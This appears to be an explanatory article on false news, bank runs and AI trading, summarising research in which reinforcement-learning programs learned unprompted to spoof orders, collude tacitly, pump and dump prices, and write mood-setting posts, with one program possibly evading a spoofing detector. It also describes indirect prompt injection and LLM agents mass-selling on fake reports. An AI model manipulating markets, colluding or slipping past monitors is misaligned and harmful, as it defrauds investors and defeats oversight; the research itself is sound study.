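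Small companies are also more exposed because fewer people follow them. *Fake News in Financial Markets* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2017) studied fake articles about companies. The articles moved small companies' share prices for a while before the prices fell back, but the study found no such pattern for large companies. At small and mid-sized companies, the fake articles also tended to coincide with press releases and insiders' trades, a possible sign that some of the companies were manipulating their own shares.

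### Does AI make false news more dangerous?

AI has made false news easier to produce. In one test, language models produced 1,000 tweets in under a minute. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* describes disinformation changing from work that needs many human operators to something close to industrial automation. Bots can then repeat the story to make it look widely believed.

But producing the false news was not the hard part of the four episodes. Jakob wrote his press release on a college computer, the 2013 tweet was one sentence long, and the tariff headline needed no forgery. The only episode that involved AI had the smallest effect. In all the episodes with large price moves, the news came through channels that traders already trusted. AI could help an attacker get into those channels indirectly, by making it easier to write the deceptive emails used to steal a journalist's password.

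Fluent false news can also be easy to catch. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of how hard AI-written falsehoods are to check, includes a fake news story about the Federal Reserve's meeting of 20 March 2024. The story correctly reported that the Fed had held interest rates at 5.25–5.50%, but falsely added that the S&P 500 had plunged 2.4%. A member of the public might need a while to separate the true part from the false, but a trader would only have to look at the index, which had risen that day.

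In 2008, regulators worried about banks that were "too big to fail". Lin, the law professor whose concerns about financial deepfakes came up earlier, writes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that with AI they should also watch for threats that are "too fast to stop", meaning that false information could destabilise the financial system before anyone can correct it.

The 2013 and 2023 hoaxes support only part of Lin's argument. Both times, prices had stopped falling before officials denied the false reports, so nobody could have stopped the fall in time. But the same speed brought prices back within minutes, too soon for most of the lasting harm described earlier, so no intervention was needed.

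This reply has weaknesses, though. These hoaxes are famous partly because people exposed them quickly, and a false story that nobody ever exposed would not be on the list. Each hoax was also a single message. Traders would need longer to check dozens of matching fakes that seemed to come from independent sources, and AI would be a real help in producing them. No known attack has worked this way. The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) raises the possibility that investors keep acting on a story even after they know it is false. Any such effect on large indexes must be small, judging by how completely they recovered. False stories could last longer in a market where people already expect bad news. Hilotin's *When fake news meets oil markets* makes that case for oil during the recent conflict involving Iran.

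### When a false belief comes true

A share price that falls on false news should recover when the truth comes out, but a bank may not, because a rumour that it is in trouble can lead depositors to withdraw so much money that it gets into real difficulty.

Imagine a bank that owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash and $98 million in loans, so its assets are worth $8 million more than it owes. Loans are slow to sell, and a buyer who knows the bank is in a hurry will pay only 80 cents on the dollar. If depositors withdraw $30 million, the bank pays out its cash and sells $25 million of loans to raise the other $20 million. It loses $5 million on the sale but survives. If they withdraw $50 million, it has to sell $50 million of loans for $40 million. It has $48 million of loans left and still owes $50 million, so it has failed, although every loan was good. Depositors who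 see others leaving are therefore right to withdraw quickly, unless insurance covers their money.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lost more than $42 billion of deposits in one day in March 2023, while its customers discussed its problems on Twitter. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compared American banks during the panic. Shares of banks that people had already been tweeting about heavily fell 4.3 percentage points more than those of other banks. Among banks vulnerable to a run, the heavily tweeted ones also lost more deposits. More attention raised the risk, especially when users retweeted widely, but negative wording did not.

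The same thing happens in calmer times. Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, sorted American banks from 2009 to 2022 into three groups by the number of tweets about them. When a bank's profits fell, some depositors withdrew their money, and this response was 74% stronger in the most-discussed group than in the least-discussed. This response appeared only in "non-core" deposits, such as large fixed-term ones above the insurance limit. Banks don't attract tweets at random, but the result held when the researchers compared similar banks with each other and when they used Twitter's 2017 increase in the length of tweets as a test.

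Neither study is about false news. SVB had made heavy losses on bonds, more than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and customers who ran had good reason to. *Fed's Bowman Challenges Social Media Story Behind SVB Collapse* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve now questions whether social media explains how fast the bank fell. *Bank runs historically not a 'death sentence' for banks* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that New York Fed researchers examined more than 3,000 historical runs and found that a bank's finances, more than panic, determined whether it failed. That suggests the imaginary bank above is unusually fragile. Real banks can borrow against good loans from a central bank instead of dumping them.

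A false rumour can start a run on a bank whose customers are already worried. In May 2019, a few months after Britain's Metro Bank admitted an accounting error, WhatsApp messages claimed that the bank was about to collapse, and customers queued at branches in west London to empty their safe-deposit boxes. The bank denied the rumour and survived.

The most-quoted evidence on AI and bank runs is an early 2025 British survey by the campaign group Say No to Disinfo and the consultancy Fenimore Harper Communications. After seeing AI-generated content about banks, 33.6% of the 500 participants said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely, according to Tech Monitor. The researchers projected that 1,000 adverts would lead at least 405 people to withdraw, which matches counting all of the "extremely likely" group and a quarter of the "somewhat likely" group. At an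 average balance of £8,267, that comes to about £3.3 million. They also estimated that £10 of advertising could move as much as £1 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025).

Nobody in the survey moved any money. Respondents had just been shown the story, so they gave it far more attention than someone scrolling past an advert would, and they hadn't yet heard the bank's reply. Their average balance was also about a tenth of the £85,000 that Britain's deposit insurance covered at the time, so most of them would have lost nothing if their bank had failed. The headline estimate is also hard to believe, because at the average balance it means about 120 people emptying their accounts for every £10 spent. If that were true, £10,000 could pull £1 billion out of a bank, and someone would surely have done it by now. The survey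 does show that people find such stories alarming, but it is weak evidence of how many would act.

Inertia protects banks too, because moving an account is a nuisance. AI agents that manage people's money could weaken that protection. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that such agents might move deposits faster than banks can respond (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' reluctance to switch make such bank runs unlikely any time soon.

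### What helps against false news

A fast denial is most useful where outsiders can't check the story. Emulex could have saved its shareholders a lot of money if it had had someone at work in New York to deny the false report. Banks need to back a denial with something stronger, such as a reminder that deposits are insured or a public promise of central bank lending, because a failing bank would also claim to be fine. Beall, Blask and Reynolds (2026) recommend in *Narrative Integrity Risk* that firms and regulators run exercises that simulate a viral rumour and test who answers it and how quickly. Two of the three work for a company that advises on such threats and may benefit from this advice, but the exercises are cheap enough to be worth running anyway.

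Account security addresses the most effective of the four channels. The AP hack followed repeated attempts to trick its reporters into revealing their passwords, according to ASIS International's *Hack of AP Twitter Account* (2013). ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reported that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, by which time the market had already recovered. Stronger login protection for a few hundred accounts that traders follow would probably help more than trying to detect every AI-made picture.

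News organisations can check stories before they publish them, but nobody at Internet Wire or Bloomberg had called Emulex. Afterwards, Bloomberg promised new safeguards, and Dow Jones planned to independently verify every story from Internet Wire. Twenty-five years later, CNBC displayed an unconfirmed headline and Reuters repeated it. CNBC's reporters kept telling viewers that the White House had not confirmed it, though, and one of them corrected it within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact.

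Some trading programs read the news themselves, and many people blamed them for the 2013 fall. Gandel (2013), in *Tweet retreat*, notes that less than a year earlier the futurist Jamais Cascio had predicted a very similar crash, caused by hackers' fake news and retweeting bots. Programs could be made to wait for a second, independent source. This is especially important now that a single invented article can change the forecasts of systems built on language models, as *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) found. The sources need to be independent because several outlets can repeat the same error. By the time Reuters published the tariff story, a program could have found it on X, on CNBC and on a major newswire, all of which had it from the same rumour. But most headlines are true, so a firm that waits for confirmation will usually trade later than its rivals.

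## Can trading algorithms learn to manipulate prices?

False orders can fool even trading programs that don't read the news, because many fast programs predict prices by watching the order book. In the made-up order book from earlier, buyers bid $100.00 and sellers ask $100.10. A trader who owns 200 shares wants more than $100.00 for them. She places orders to buy 10,000 shares at prices slightly below $100.00, although she doesn't want any. Other traders see heavy demand, expect the price to rise and bid $100.10. She sells them her 200 shares, making an extra $20, and cancels the big orders.

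This is spoofing, which the United States outlawed in 2010. Each round earns so little that spoofers repeat it thousands of times, in markets where a single order can be worth millions. They also risk someone filling the big orders before they can cancel them.

### Navinder Sarao and JPMorgan

Navinder Sarao traded E-mini futures from a bedroom in his parents' house in suburban London. He was among the world's biggest traders of these contracts, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020), and regularly placed orders worth tens of millions of dollars. He also placed huge orders that he cancelled before anyone could trade with them. American authorities said that he used modified commercial software and entered orders by hand, and that the lopsided order book gave a false impression of supply and demand (FIA, 2015). In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), he admitted manipulating the E-mini market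 on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, and trying to do so tens of thousands of times.

One of the 12 days was 6 May 2010, and people still disagree about how much he contributed to that day's crash. The regulators' report that autumn explained the crash without mentioning him. Five years later the CFTC (2015) alleged that he had contributed to the market conditions that led to it, which is a much weaker claim than that he caused it. News reports often lost the distinction. The headline of Associated Press' *Autistic futures trader who triggered crash spared prison* blames him entirely, while Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that he "may have contributed".

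Sarao probably helped to weaken the market that the mutual fund's sale then overwhelmed. Buyers were already withdrawing before the sale began, and his large false offers to sell would have given them another reason to stay away. But fear of a Greek default would have done the same, and Sarao admitted manipulating the market on at least 11 other days, none of which ended in a similar crash.

A court ordered Sarao to give up $12.9 million and pay a penalty of twice that, and permanently banned him from trading, according to Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation*. In the criminal case, he initially faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years. Prosecutors asked for leniency because he had helped them identify other cheats. In January 2020 the judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. He had already spent four months in a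 London jail.

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million after American authorities found that its traders had spoofed futures on precious metals and Treasuries for years. The payment was a record, and the case was one of 16 over spoofing that the CFTC filed and resolved that year, according to *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022).

### A program that found spoofing without instructions

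Sarao and JPMorgan's traders knew what they were doing. David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College whose work JPMorgan part-funded, wanted to know whether a program could end up spoofing when its only goal was profit. He used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can meet and a column for each action it can take. Each entry is an estimate of the profit that will follow from taking that action in that situation. After every trade, the program updates one entry:

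new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest experience, and ρ, slightly below 1, makes future profit count for a little less than profit today. Suppose the entry for "buy after a price fall" is $5. The program buys, earns $9 and reaches a situation whose best entry is $4. With α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.95, the latest experience is worth $9 + 0.95 × $4 = $12.80, and the entry rises to 0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $12.80 = $5.78. The program usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random, less often as it learns. The table holds only expected profit, so the program does not distinguish between a legal trade and an illegal one with the same payoff.

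Byrd's simulated market had 1,000 simple traders and ten fast programs that predicted prices from the order book. He wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its orders to train a recognizer, a neural network that scores a sequence of 20 orders and cancellations from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). On about half a million sequences that were not in its training data, the recognizer missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 honest ones. Then he ran several traders in the market.

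| Trader | Average profit a day | Recognizer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest rules | $517 | 0.00 |
| Hand-written spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.84 |
| Learning program that could not cancel orders | $405 | 0.00 |
| Learning program that could cancel orders | $61,764 | 0.76 |
| The same, with the recognizer steering it | $21,871 | 0.04 |

The learning program that could cancel orders learned to spoof without any hint to do so, and earned more than the hand-written spoofer. It also had rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders filled its false orders. Nearly all its profit came from the ten programs that read the order book. Byrd then added the recognizer. Before each move, the recognizer scored the recent sequence with each possible next action added, and the program became less likely to choose the suspicious ones.

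Byrd concludes that the steered program stayed profitable without spoofing. This is doubtful, because the program still made about 40 times as much as the honest rules did, and the order-book programs lost about 50 times as much to it as they lost when the honest rules were trading. It may have been misleading them in some way that the recognizer had not been trained to detect. Byrd points out that this method can only prevent behavior that the recognizer can identify.

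Spoofing was also fairly easy for the program to discover, because Byrd gave it six possible actions that included placing an order just below the market price and cancelling it. In an earlier experiment that Tsaknaki and colleagues describe, the researchers supplied spoofing as a ready-made action, so the program only had to learn when spoofing was profitable.

### Making money from price impact alone

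In theory, a trader can also manipulate a price without placing false orders. A round trip, which means buying and selling the same amount, normally loses money. In the exceptions, called *dynamic arbitrage*, the trades v₁, v₂, …, v_T add up to zero but the expected cash at the end is above zero. The trader needs no opinion about what the asset is worth, because all the profit comes from how the trades move the price.

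Price manipulation can be profitable when price impact is permanent and grows more slowly than order size. Suppose an order for n shares permanently moves the price by √n dollars and fills halfway between the old price and the new one. A trader buys nine shares one at a time. Each purchase adds $1, so the price climbs from $100 to $109 and the shares cost $940.50. Selling all nine in one order then lowers the price by only $3, to $106, and brings in $967.50, a profit of $27. If impact were proportional to size, the sale would return the price to $100 and the profit would be zero.

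Tsaknaki and colleagues gave their simulated market this kind of impact and trained a reinforcement learning program in it for 500 practice runs. They compared it with a conventional method that starts from the correct equations but has to estimate the numbers in them from past trades. With 5,000 past trades to work from, the conventional method earned more than twice as much as the learning program when prices were calm. At an intermediate level of volatility, it roughly broke even, while the learning program still made a small, steady profit. With only 500 past trades, the conventional method's estimates were so poor that it lost money at every level of volatility. At the highest level, every method failed, even one given the correct equations and numbers.

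That highest level is the realistic one, since the researchers based it on how much Microsoft's shares moved in April 2018. Their intermediate level is less than a fifth of it. The reward at each step also favored buying, and when the researchers reversed its sign, the program sold first instead. So part of the pattern came from the reward, not from anything the program had learned about the market.

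Real price impact doesn't seem to work this way either. Under the square-root law, splitting a trade into small orders barely changes its effect on the price. Buying nine shares in the example would therefore raise the price by about $3 however the trader split the purchase, and the trader would lose about $9 on the round trip.

### Programs that learn to cooperate

Learning programs that trade in the same market can affect each other. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the University of Pennsylvania and Yan Ji of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology studied this in two papers. The earlier one, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulates a market with two Q-learning programs that know what an asset is really worth. They trade alongside people who buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders.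 If the programs buy a lot of an undervalued asset, the price jumps and both make less profit, so a cartel would have each of them buy less.

The programs learned to hold back their trading even though they could not communicate. When there was little random trading, their profits were about 10% higher than under competition, about three-quarters of the way to those of a perfect cartel. They used a *price trigger* based on the previous price, which each program could see. If that price had moved much further than usual, both programs traded aggressively for about two rounds and then held back again. The aggressive trading reduced everyone's profit, so it was unprofitable for either program to take more than its share. When the researchers hid the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

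When there was a lot of random trading, the programs also held back, but because of a flaw in how they learn. Other people's random orders can cause bigger losses on large trades. After one very bad result, the entry for a large trade can fall so low that the program stops making that trade and never corrects the entry. An entry raised by good luck does get corrected, because the program keeps making the trade and the average comes back down. Over time, the programs stop making large trades. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", and it was more profitable when there was more random trading.

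In both kinds of cooperation, the programs trade too little on what they know, so prices reflect less information and the market has less liquidity. This doesn't create a false price in the usual sense. It would hurt other investors a little every day, and would help an attacker only by reducing liquidity.

In the later study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), trading programs did learn to manipulate prices. These programs plan ahead, working out how a trade now will change the situation they face later. The market also contains trend followers, who buy when the price is rising and sell when it is falling. The programs learned to buy together until the price was above the asset's real value, then sell together to the trend followers who had joined in. They could also do the reverse, pushing the price too low and then buying the asset back. Goldstein (2026)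 describes the end of the cycle as a "crash-like reversal".

Human traders would find such a scheme hard to keep up without talking to each other. Once the price is high, each wants to sell before the others do. And if someone pulls out before much of a bubble has formed, the others have little means of punishing them. The programs sustained the scheme with a more elaborate form of the price trigger, but only when trend following was strong.

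### A trading program that also writes posts

Trading programs could also learn to spread false news. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a reinforcement learning program two controls, with no information about what the second one did. The first set how much to buy or sell. The second set the mood, from extremely negative to extremely positive, of a social media post that a small language model wrote about the share. Another program read the posts in a simulated feed and traded on their overall mood.

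In tests on nine securities using records of real Nasdaq orders, its average profit rose from about $533 a day without posts to about $803 with them. Byrd takes this as evidence that it learned to use the posts to move prices. But the program reading the feed lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so the rest of the extra $270 must have come from somewhere else. Some may have come from the replayed historical orders, which could not react to anything. Luck could also explain it, because profits typically varied by around $2,000 from one run to the next, and there were only 180 runs of each kind. The program reading the feed also never learned to distrust it. Byrd suggests replacing that program with one that can learn, which would be a much better test.

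### Would this work in a real market?

Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that such experiments carry over well to real markets, because human volunteers may behave differently in a laboratory but programs don't. That is a fair point about the programs, but the simulated market can still differ from a real one. The ten order-book programs in Byrd's spoofing experiment lost money day after day and never changed their method, whereas a real firm would have switched them off. The experiment also had no exchange or regulator watching for suspicious orders, and no compliance department at the learning program's own firm.

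Learning also takes a long time. The programs of Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before their behavior settled. At one round a second during New York trading hours, 20 million would take more than three years and 50 billion about 8,500. A firm could train its program in a simulation instead, but then the program would learn to exploit the simulation, and the same tactics might not work on real traders. The two programs in those experiments also used identical learning methods. Something close to this could happen in real markets, because firms may well buy similar systems from the same few suppliers.

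Most trading firms don't give AI this much freedom yet, judging by the Financial Markets Standards Board's review, but reinforcement learning is already used in live markets. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC approved a Nasdaq order type that uses it, and that large hedge funds are adopting AI.

Nobody has published evidence of a program learning to manipulate a live financial market. Fair Observer's *How AI-Powered Collusion in Stock Trading Could Hurt Price Formation* (2023) found none when it reported on an early version of the collusion study. The closest real case is in shops, where studies cited by Dou and colleagues found that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion and higher prices. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring because, according to Goldstein, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. A program that had learned to spoof would leave the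 same trail of cancelled orders as a person. It might not even break American law, since reckless trading is not spoofing under the CFTC's guidance.

The programs in all these experiments were rewarded for profit, which is easy to learn from because trades produce frequent results. A saboteur would have to reward something else, such as a large fall in the price. Large falls are so rare in live markets that a program would have almost nothing to learn from. It could be trained in a simulation, but the simulation would need to accurately model how thousands of other traders react to falling prices, which nobody foresaw in May 2010.

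A saboteur who only wanted to spoof wouldn't need a program that learns, since Sarao managed with modified off-the-shelf software. The planning programs are a bigger worry, because an attacker could benefit from them without owning any. If several firms used them in a market full of trend followers, the programs might push a price further down after someone else had started the fall, because doing so was profitable. How likely that is depends on whether the simulations' assumptions hold in real markets. For instance, the simulated planning programs have access to the asset's true value, which few real traders know.

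## What happens when AI trading agents are deceived?

Spoofing fools programs that read the order book. AI trading agents also read news, company filings and social media, which gives an attacker more places to plant false information. Someone can sell a share short, plant a false story about the company, and leave the rest of the selling to other people's agents, without owning those agents or breaking into them.

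In the 2010s, researchers made image-recognition programs mislabel photographs by altering them too slightly for anyone to notice. More recently, researchers have tried similar methods on trading agents. Wang and Saxena, who simulated the crash described at the start, list five such studies. In one, misleading headlines cut the profit of a trading system built on a language model. Another tracked how poisoned social media posts spread between agents that shared the work of trading. All five studies measured the harm to the deceived system, but none measured the effect on the market.

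*Indirect prompt injection* means hiding a command in a web page or document so that a model reading the text follows it. In tests that Wang and Saxena cite, hidden commands worked in 11% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27% against GPT-5.3-Codex and 30% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents in those tests weren't traders, and newer models have come out since. False news may be harder to defend against than hidden commands, because a plausible headline contains no command for a filter to detect.

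### Fifteen designs without an emergency stop

Wang and Saxena started with 127 research papers and kept the 15 that described an AI trading agent in enough detail to check against a list of safeguards. None described a way to halt trades without first waiting for the language model to respond. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, copies the structure of a trading firm, with AI analysts, researchers and a risk team that debate every decision. In its fastest configuration, it took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision, about as long as the steepest part of the 2010 crash.

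Fourteen of the 15 designs use news, but none of the papers described an agent that both recorded where a news item came from and looked for a second source before trading.

Seven of the designs have published code, which the researchers examined with the help of another AI model. None of the releases enforced a maximum loss or holding outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss price was a field the model filled in on its report. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk-monitoring agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither. A limit set only in the model's instructions is weak protection, because text the model reads later can override it.

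All seven are research prototypes, though, and none can send an order to a broker. Commercial products may well have safeguards that their makers don't publish. American brokers must also block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, whether a person or a program wrote them. But a deceived agent can do damage within these limits by selling shares its owner holds.

### Three models and a false report

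Wang and Saxena then tested three commercial models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, saw recent prices, and had to choose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares. In half the cases it also saw an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The researchers varied how far the price had moved in the last five minutes and whether the holding was already losing money. Each model answered 324 times.

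DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold their whole holding. In a follow-up with Luna and DeepSeek, the results changed little when the researchers replaced the report with a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation, or added analysts' summaries and a cautious risk manager to the instructions.

For a single investor, selling is a defensible answer. Selling 300 Microsoft shares has no noticeable effect on the price, and if the report is true, the price will probably be lower tomorrow. The models also could not check the story. An agent with web search could at least look for a second report, but the only cautious answer in this test was to hold.

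Without a headline, the three models behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if the holding was losing money.

The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes. Three were described earlier: the Emulex press release, the hacked AP tweet and the Pentagon explosion. The fourth was a 2022 tweet announcing free insulin, from a verified account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly.

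| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013, without Obama's name | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |

Luna held in 318 of its 324 answers on the two explosion stories, and in 307 of them the stated reason was that the report needed confirmation. Holding was right, but Luna sold on the unsourced accounting story about three times in four and on the forged press release every time. It should be more cautious about accounting claims than about reported explosions, because false accounting claims are harder to check.

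When the AP tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of answers, and most of the others referred to the 2013 hack or called the story a hoax. When the tweet referred to "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of answers. The model had apparently memorised the hoax, which would not help it recognise a new false story.

### How a few hundred agents crash a simulated market

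To see what happens when many agents respond like this at once, Wang and Saxena simulated an hour of trading in one share worth exactly $100. Each second, the price changes as follows:

change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a small random amount

Here λ is the price impact of a single share. It starts at $0.0004, so an agent that sells its 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. When the price has been volatile, λ rises to as much as five times its starting value, to imitate the way liquidity disappeared in 2010. "Value traders", who know that the share is worth $100, counter the fall by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100.

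The price therefore stops falling at roughly the point where the value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells. If others sell 200 shares a second, that point is $2.50 below the true value, because 200 ÷ 80 = 2.5. In one test without an attacker, someone sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, and the price falls 2.6%.

Four hundred agents hold the same number of shares between them, but each agent makes one decision every 240 seconds, the delay that the researchers measured in TradingAgents, and sells everything in a single order. If all of them sell, they sell 500 shares a second, and the balancing point is $6.25 below the true value. Thinning liquidity then makes the price swing further.

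The fake report of an SEC investigation lowered the price by only 0.1% when the market had no agents. With 100 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, it caused a crash, defined as a fall of at least 5%, in 2% of runs. The crash rate rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The results for the other two models were similar, even though Luna sold less often.

With 400 agents, the price fell almost 10% on average. In one run that the researchers plotted, it returned to normal within minutes. The agents' owners ended up about 5.2% worse off than if they had kept their shares, or roughly $620,000 in total. An attacker who had sold the share short beforehand would have made money, as would the value traders. The fraud would be profitable, but a crash in one small share that lasts only minutes seems unlikely to weaken a country.

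The agents could also worsen a fall that someone else had started. In a test modelled on the 2010 crash, a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell 17.3%, because the falling value of their holdings led them to sell too. With 800, it fell 23.7%. Luna agents made no difference, since that model didn't trade on price moves alone. The evidence for this effect is weaker than for the headline's effect, because each probability came from only nine answers and the models responded much less consistently to prices.

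### Which safeguards worked

Wang and Saxena then tried several safeguards. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Safeguard | Fake report | Someone sells 120,000 shares | Someone sells 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
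| Hard limits on each agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source, limits and freeze | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The trading pause copies the one that American exchanges use for large companies' shares, which starts when the price moves too far from its recent average. It did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake report and 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over several minutes, so the average fell along with the price. In the 220,000-share sale, the pause started about twice per run and reduced the damage, but the agents still made the price fall further.

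The automatic freeze worked best on its own. It blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall, without consulting the language model. The hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. They kept the agents from adding to the biggest sale, but 6% of runs with the fake report still crashed because the agents had sold before they lost anything. The freeze and the limits use only prices and holdings, so a broker could apply both without knowing what the agent had read or which model it used.

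Requiring a second source eliminated the effect of the fake report. But this check can't help when agents sell because the price is falling, and it has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the report crashed the market in 88% of runs. Checking where a story came from may not be enough either, because the four real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, accounts with verification badges and a genuine press release service, all of which might have passed.

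Stop-loss orders made the price falls much worse because they sell the agent's holding, whereas the hard limits only stop it from trading. When set to trigger at a 3% loss, they turned 400 of 450 test shocks into a collapse of more than half the price. The first sales triggered other agents' stop-loss orders, and those sales triggered more. This is the feedback selling described earlier, strong enough here that the fall didn't stop on its own. Adding the automatic freeze didn't help in the biggest sale, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

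The freeze can also halt agents needlessly. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser setting cut those figures to 0.2 and 1.5. The freeze didn't seem to trap investors in an overpriced share, though. When the researchers lowered the share's true value by 8%, agents without safeguards pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners would have done better to hold. With the freeze and the limits, the price ended almost exactly at the new value.

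The simulation probably understates the risk of freezing AI agents, because only they freeze and the value traders keep buying throughout. In May 2010, similar automatic stops took buyers out of the market. If AI agents ever did much of a market's buying, freezing them all at once could deepen a fall in prices.

### From the simulation to a real market

Some variations the researchers tested weaken their main result. In the main simulation, every agent took 240 seconds to decide. When each agent had its own delay, between one and ten minutes, the orders were more spread out and 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Doubling the number of value traders prevented crashes with 200 agents but not with 400. Giving the agents different instructions, such as to act as a cautious retiree or a day trader, had a similar effect.

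The number of agents also sounds less alarming when measured in money. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the same stock, while the average agent account at Robinhood held perhaps $1,700 in October. Three hundred simulated agents therefore hold as much as about 5,300 average accounts with all their money in one thinly traded company. In a market five times as deep, a crash took about 1,500 agents, which Wang and Saxena point out is equal to about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But those 1,500 agents hold $45 million, equal to about 18% of all the money in Robinhood's agent accounts. Such a crash may be realistic for few stocks at present, though that could change quickly if the accounts grow.

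The value traders are a crude stand-in for professional investors. A hedge fund that saw a sound company's shares selling for 9% less than they were worth would probably buy more than the simulation allows, and buy faster as the price fell further. But the value traders know that the share is worth exactly $100, whereas professionals who had just read that the SEC was investigating the company would not, and many would wait before buying. It isn't obvious which of these two differences matters more.

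The simulation also makes the size of the fall depend heavily on how fast people sell. That may be realistic for a rush like the one in 2010, but the simulation doesn't test this assumption.

Most runs used probabilities from the earlier decision test, which might have missed how a model reacts to a crash in progress. As a check, other runs had Luna make each agent's decisions live in the ten minutes after the fake report. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine out of ten of these runs, the same as before.

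### Do AI traders behave alike?

The crash caused by the fake report depends on the models responding alike, and they mostly did respond alike to bad news. When the researchers divided the agents equally among the three models, the report still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents. The models' responses to falling prices differed more, so mixing them reduced the effect of the 220,000-share sale. The sale lowered the price by 12.8%, compared with 17.3% when every agent behaved like DeepSeek.

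Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models on one set of tests. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions had four possible answers, they would agree about 33% of the time by chance. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common, even across companies. In another study, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. So a market may have less variety than it appears to, even if every firm buys from a different supplier.

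Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested how AI agents behave without any news. (The first author is Maxime Saxena of University College London, not the Saxena of the crash study.) They put 15 models into a laboratory market that economists had first used with human volunteers. Six agents forecast the price of an asset in each of 50 rounds and earn more when their forecasts are accurate. The forecasts themselves set the price:

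price = (average forecast for the next round + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 ÷ 1.05 = 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. Optimistic forecasts are almost self-fulfilling, so agents can be badly wrong about the asset's value and still forecast its price fairly well.

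Some models kept the price near 60, while others pushed it above 300. The results were least predictable when the researchers mixed the models. The same mixture could produce a calm market in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents came from models that formed bubbles on their own. Advanced models that forecast the true value among themselves switched to following the trend when other agents did. This could earn them more money but also make prices more volatile.

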